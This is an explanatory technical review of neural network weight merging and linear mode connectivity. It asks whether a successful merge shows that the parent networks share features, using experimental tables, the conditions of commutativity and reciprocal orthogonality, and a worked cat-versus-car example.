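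On BERT models fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, the method separated the first eight of the twelve blocks from the last four. The broad pattern was the same for three random seeds, and CKA showed similar groups. Gao and colleagues then trained only some of the last blocks and kept the pretrained weights in the others. Accuracy was 97.9% when they trained the whole model, 97.4% for the last four blocks, 97.2% for the last three, 96.7% for the last two and 93.1% for the last one. Accuracy fell gradually at first, with no sharp change at the boundary the method found. A smaller model made from only the first four blocks also reached 97.9%, so the task did not require the distinct group of later blocks.

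## Does a successful merge show shared features?

If a neuron in network A responds to fur and its partner in network B responds to wheels, averaging them gives a neuron that responds weakly to both. Averaging therefore seems to preserve only what aligned neurons have in common. The argument is that if the merged network still works, the aligned neurons must have responded alike to everything the task requires, so the original networks share features.

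Khan and colleagues, who call merging "the sister of neural network interpretability" in the subtitle of their survey, rely on a similar idea. They suggest aligning networks trained on similar tasks to find the parameters the networks have in common, and merging networks trained on different samples of data to find the parameters that matter regardless of the sample. They also propose using OTFusion or ZipIt to look for the parameters responsible for toxic output in several language models. These are ideas for future research, and they depend on whether a merge preserves only what the parent networks share.

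### Evidence from activations

The best support for the argument comes from *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, which compares activations as well as accuracy. Let a_l(θ) be the activations in layer l of a network with weights θ. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1, there is a positive number c such that

c a_l(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) = α a_l(θ_A) + (1 − α) a_l(θ_B).

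In other words, mixing the weights has the same effect on each layer as mixing the activations, apart from a change of scale. (The word "feature" in this name refers to a layer's whole list of activations.)

The experiments used fully connected networks, VGG-16 and ResNets trained to classify images. Some pairs were linearly connected because they had shared the early part of their training, and others because Git Re-Basin had aligned them. In both cases, the equation held closely in almost every layer. The parents' activations clearly differed, so the equation did not hold merely because they were identical.

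The paper proves that two conditions together are enough for this property. One is that ReLU acts like a linear function on the mixtures involved, so that applying it before or after mixing gives the same result. The other, called commutativity, is

(W_A − W_B)(a_A − a_B) = 0,

where a_A and a_B are the activations entering a layer and W_A and W_B are that layer's weights. Weight matching makes the first factor smaller, and activation matching makes the second smaller. In the experiments the product was close to zero even though neither factor was. The two networks' weights differed mainly in ways that did not affect the differences between their activations.

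Commutativity suggests that one network's later layers can use the other's activations. The paper tested this by joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other, without training a layer to translate between them. The combined networks worked, which is better evidence of compatible representations than a merged network's accuracy.

### Agreement in the directions that matter

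Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that weight matching barely brings the two networks' weights closer together, though one might expect it to work that way. They also estimated the loss barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two parent networks, which should be accurate if the parents are close enough.

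| Networks | Reduction in weight distance | Estimated barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. If the weights are uncorrelated before matching and have the same overall size in both networks, these reductions imply a cosine similarity after matching of only about 0.13 between the VGG11 networks and 0.36 between the MNIST networks, where 1 would mean identical weights.

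The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into parts. Each part takes the component of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and sends the result along an output direction. Independently trained networks had nearly the same singular values but different directions. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions with large singular values, and the activations entering the hidden layers lay mostly along those directions. The weights could therefore differ greatly along other directions without much effect on the output.

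This supports the argument for shared features, but the agreement was modest. On a scale where 1 means all the directions match, VGG11 and ResNet20 scored at most about 0.2, even when the comparison left out directions with small singular values.

### Networks that rely on different cues

If merging requires shared features, networks that use different features should fail to merge. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures and choosing its position according to the class. A network trained on these pictures can classify them by the position of the box and ignore the object. They trained the comparison network on pictures without boxes, and it learned to recognise the objects.

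Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. Moving the box to a random position greatly reduced the accuracy of the network trained with boxes but did not affect the other network, so the two were dissimilar. The researchers easily found curved low-loss paths between them but found no straight one, even after activation matching. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports a similar separation between networks that generalise in different ways.

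These experiments support the idea that networks that merge successfully share mechanisms, at least for the networks tested. However, Lubana and colleagues argue in general only that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. Even if this is true, networks with different mechanisms could still be connected.

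### A merge with nothing in common

A small example shows that they can be. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from cars, and in the training pictures every cat is indoors and every car is on a street. The inputs are x1 for a cat's shape, x2 for a car's shape, x3 for an indoor background and x4 for a street. Each input is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not, and a positive output means "cat".

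Network A uses hidden neurons 1 and 2, and network B uses neurons 3 and 4. All other weights are zero. Each cell in the table gives a neuron's incoming signal, followed by its outgoing weight:

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1, +1 | x2, −1 | unused | unused | f_A = r(x1) − r(x2) |
| B | unused | unused | x3, +1 | x4, −1 | f_B = r(x3) − r(x4) |
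| Average | ½x1, +½ | ½x2, −½ | ½x3, +½ | ½x4, −½ | (f_A + f_B)/4 |

Averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weights, so each parent's contribution shrinks to a quarter. The merged output is therefore half that of an ensemble, (f_A + f_B)/2. For a cat indoors, both parents output 1 and the merged network outputs ½, which still gives the correct class. Elsewhere on the line between the networks, the output is α²f_A + (1 − α)²f_B. Accuracy on pictures like the training ones therefore stays at 100% along the whole line, even though A does not use the background and B does not use the shape.

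A successful merge does not necessarily show shared features, because a useful neuron can be matched with an unused one. Averaging the two weakens the useful neuron's signal but does not mix it with another signal.

Even a merge of closely matched neurons would not prove that they detect the same feature. Git Re-Basin's weight matching would pair A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 3, and A's neuron 2 with B's neuron 4, because their outgoing weights agree. The merged neurons would respond to ½(x1 + x3) and ½(x2 + x4), and the merged network would classify every training picture correctly. Activation matching would produce the same pairs, because shape and background always occur together in those pictures.

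### Connectivity without permutation

Trained networks can come close to the example with separate neurons. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* averaged independently trained networks without aligning them and found that accuracy approached that of the parents as the networks became wider. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, relative to the parents' average:

| Networks | Width, relative to standard | No permutation (points) | Weight matching (points) |
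|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 times | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16 times | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16 times | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 times | 2.7 | 5.1 |

At these widths, weight matching gave worse averages in three of the four cases, though the results varied widely between pairs. Accuracy also stayed high when the neurons were shuffled at random before averaging, so their stored order did not just happen to match.

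The explanation is a condition called reciprocal orthogonality. It requires that, in every layer after the first,

W_A a_B = 0 and W_B a_A = 0,

so each network's weights give zero when applied to the other's activations. Suppose the averaged network's activations entering a layer are ½(a_A + a_B). The layer then computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A).

The last two terms vanish, which leaves the two networks' own computations side by side. If ReLU also acts linearly on their sum, the same thing happens in the next layer. After l layers, a mixture of the networks has the activations

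α^l a_l(θ_A) + (1 − α)^l a_l(θ_B).

At the midpoint of two networks with four layers of weights, the final scores are an eighth of the ensemble's. This doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the predicted probabilities too uncertain, which raises the loss. Temperature calibration corrects this by multiplying all the scores by one suitable constant before the softmax. After calibration, the loss barriers without permutation were between 0.01 and 0.09.

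Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. As width increased, W_A a_B became smaller relative to W_A a_A in every layer after the first. Most neurons in the wide networks were barely active, and the active neurons of the two networks overlapped less as the layers got wider. Wide networks also tolerate large random changes to their weights, but this would not explain why the merged network's scores shrink and need rescaling.

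The effect depends on training as well as width. With weight decay of 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.003, the merged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, and their computations interfered with each other. The paper attributes this to the weight matrices using more directions when weight decay is weak, which leaves fewer for a second network.

### Choosing an order that keeps the networks apart

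In later work, Ito and colleagues showed that suitable permutations can reduce interference without such extreme widths. For each hidden layer they look for the permutation P that minimises the average over inputs of

‖W_A P a_B‖² + ‖W_B Pᵀ a_A‖²,

where the weights belong to the next layer. The sum is zero if neither network's activations affect the other's computation. Each layer can be solved separately, because reordering the outputs of the next layer doesn't change the size of either term.

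Since P appears twice in each term, this is a quadratic problem and is hard to solve exactly. The method searches over soft matches, which are transport plans between two layers of equal width, and rounds the result to a permutation. It uses much the same mathematics as neuron matching but has a different goal. One version estimates the activations from 1% of the training images, and another replaces them with the previous layer's weights and needs no data for the search.

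The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three pairs of networks trained on the same data. The fully connected networks have 512 neurons per hidden layer, and the widths of the other networks are multiples of the standard width.

| Networks | Parents | Plain average | Weight matching | Low interference, weights only | Low interference, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
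| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, 1 times | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 16 times | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, 2 times | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, 32 times | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 | 73.2 |

On MNIST, the same pairs of networks merge well whether one puts similar neurons together or keeps the two computations apart, so one can't tell from the merge's accuracy which happened. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, keeping the computations apart works better, even at the standard width, though the ResNets still had to be much wider than usual.

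Ito and colleagues found something similar in their earlier analysis of weight matching, where they also chose permutations by directly minimising the loss of the averaged network. For VGG11, this gave a low barrier of 0.06 but not the agreement that weight matching produces. The distance between the weights did not shrink, and the alignment score for the main directions was only 0.04.

### Merging networks trained for different tasks

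In their 2026 experiments, Ito and colleagues also merged networks trained on different data. In one test, network A classified handwritten digits from MNIST and network B classified clothing from Fashion-MNIST. In another, each network had learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with no class in common. After choosing the permutations, they added the two networks' weights instead of averaging them. For networks without biases, the sum gives the same predicted classes as the average but avoids the shrinking scores.

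The parent networks used the same outputs for different classes. The output for the digit 0 also stood for the first type of clothing, and the first output of the CIFAR-10 networks stood for both class 0 and class 5. The merged network could therefore classify a picture without identifying which dataset it came from.

For ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, the merged network reached 83.3% accuracy on the combined CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble. MuDSC, which matches neurons by both weights and activations, reached 65.3%. In the other tests, the low-interference merges were slightly less accurate than the ensemble but far more accurate than the similarity-based merges. Weight matching did worse than plain averaging in every case.

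The digit and clothing networks gave the closest approximation to an ensemble, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the merged network's scores and the ensemble's. On ResNet-20, the merged network beat the ensemble, so the two parents' computations were probably not perfectly separate in that case.

These results are the strongest evidence against inferring shared features from a successful merge. The parents may still have had features in common, since networks for digits and clothing may both detect edges, for example, but the merge succeeded without matching those features.

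The results also limit what one can conclude from the experiment with boxes. Lubana and colleagues aligned their networks with activation matching, which looks for similar neurons. A permutation chosen instead to reduce interference might connect the same two networks.

### A failed merge does not show different features

Two networks can have the same features and still merge badly. In the simplest case, one network is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered, and averaging their weights can produce a useless network. Alignment solves this case, but a merge can still fail after alignment for several other reasons.

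A merge may fail because the alignment ignores a symmetry of the architecture. Lubana and colleagues expected symmetries other than permutations to matter little for networks trained by SGD. But in tests by Theus and colleagues, rotating the residual stream removed most or all of the barrier that remained after permutation, although the parent networks and their features were the same.

Averaging weights can also damage activations even when the neurons are matched reasonably well. REPAIR recovered much of the lost accuracy by rescaling neurons, without changing the matches. In very wide networks, a loss barrier may reflect only the scale of the output scores, which temperature calibration corrects.

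Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that perform the same tests in different layers. Their classifications are identical, so any change to the input affects both in the same way, and they count as mechanistically similar. Yet no reordering of neurons within layers gives a low-loss straight path between them. This contradicts the claim that the lack of a low-loss straight path implies different mechanisms, unless moving a computation to another layer also counts as a symmetry.

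Khan and colleagues interpret failed merges more cautiously than successful ones. Drawing on the 2024 analysis of weight matching, they suggest that networks trained on the same task may be hard to merge because their singular directions differ, even if their features are the same. For networks trained on different tasks, they think different features are a more likely cause.

### Telling similarity from non-interference

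*Do We Really Need Permutations?* argues that the two explanations of a successful merge are incompatible. Commutativity tends to hold when two networks' weights are close, while reciprocal orthogonality requires them to be nearly orthogonal. In an intermediate case, some parts of the networks could agree and others could stay separate, so it helps to measure each layer. The following measurements would distinguish the two:

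| Measurement | Nearly identical networks | Networks that do not interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Size of W_A a_B relative to W_A a_A | about 1 | about 0 |
| W_A a_A + W_B a_B compared with W_A a_B + W_B a_A | equal | very different |
| Size of the averaged weight matrix relative to a parent's | about 1 | about 0.71 if the matrices are orthogonal |
| Shares of A and B in layer l of a mixture | α and 1 − α | proportional to α^l and (1 − α)^l |

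The last measurement does not work at the midpoint, where the shares are equal in both cases. Because layerwise linear feature connectivity allows for a change of scale, even the cat and car networks satisfy its equation there. At α = ¾, the ratio between the shares in the third layer would be 3 to 1 for similar networks and 27 to 1 for networks that do not interfere. Cosine similarity is a poor way to detect this difference, because the two mixtures have a cosine similarity of 0.96 even if the parents' activations are orthogonal and equally large. Estimating each parent's share by regression would separate the two cases more clearly.

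Ito and colleagues ran another test with a third network. They aligned networks B and C to A, then compared B and C, which they had not aligned to each other directly. With weight matching, the main directions of B and C also agreed to some extent, as they should if all three networks share them. Weight matching also gave a lower barrier between B and C than permutations chosen by minimising the loss. In the cat and car example, a third network could also avoid A by using neurons 3 and 4, but it would then collide with B. In a very wide layer it might find other unused neurons, so this test is most informative when the layer has few spare neurons.

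These measurements show how a merge combines its parents, but not whether the parents have the same features. If A's two neurons are copied into positions 3 and 4 of another network, the two networks share every feature but do not interfere. Moving the copies back to positions 1 and 2, which changes only the order of the neurons, makes the networks identical.

Testing for shared features requires changing the input. Placing the cat on a street changes the mixture's output to α² − (1 − α)². The mixture classifies the image as "cat" when A has the larger share and "car" when B does, so the parents rely on different cues. If both relied on shape, changing the background would make no difference at any α. Lubana and colleagues include this kind of test in their definition of mechanistic connectivity, which requires a path with low loss on the altered inputs as well as the original ones.

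Their networks trained with and without boxes could be used to test this directly. One could choose permutations that reduce interference between the two networks, merge them, and then move the boxes to random positions. If accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two networks on the original pictures, but fell towards the box-reliant parent once the boxes moved, this would show that a merge can succeed between networks known to rely on different features.
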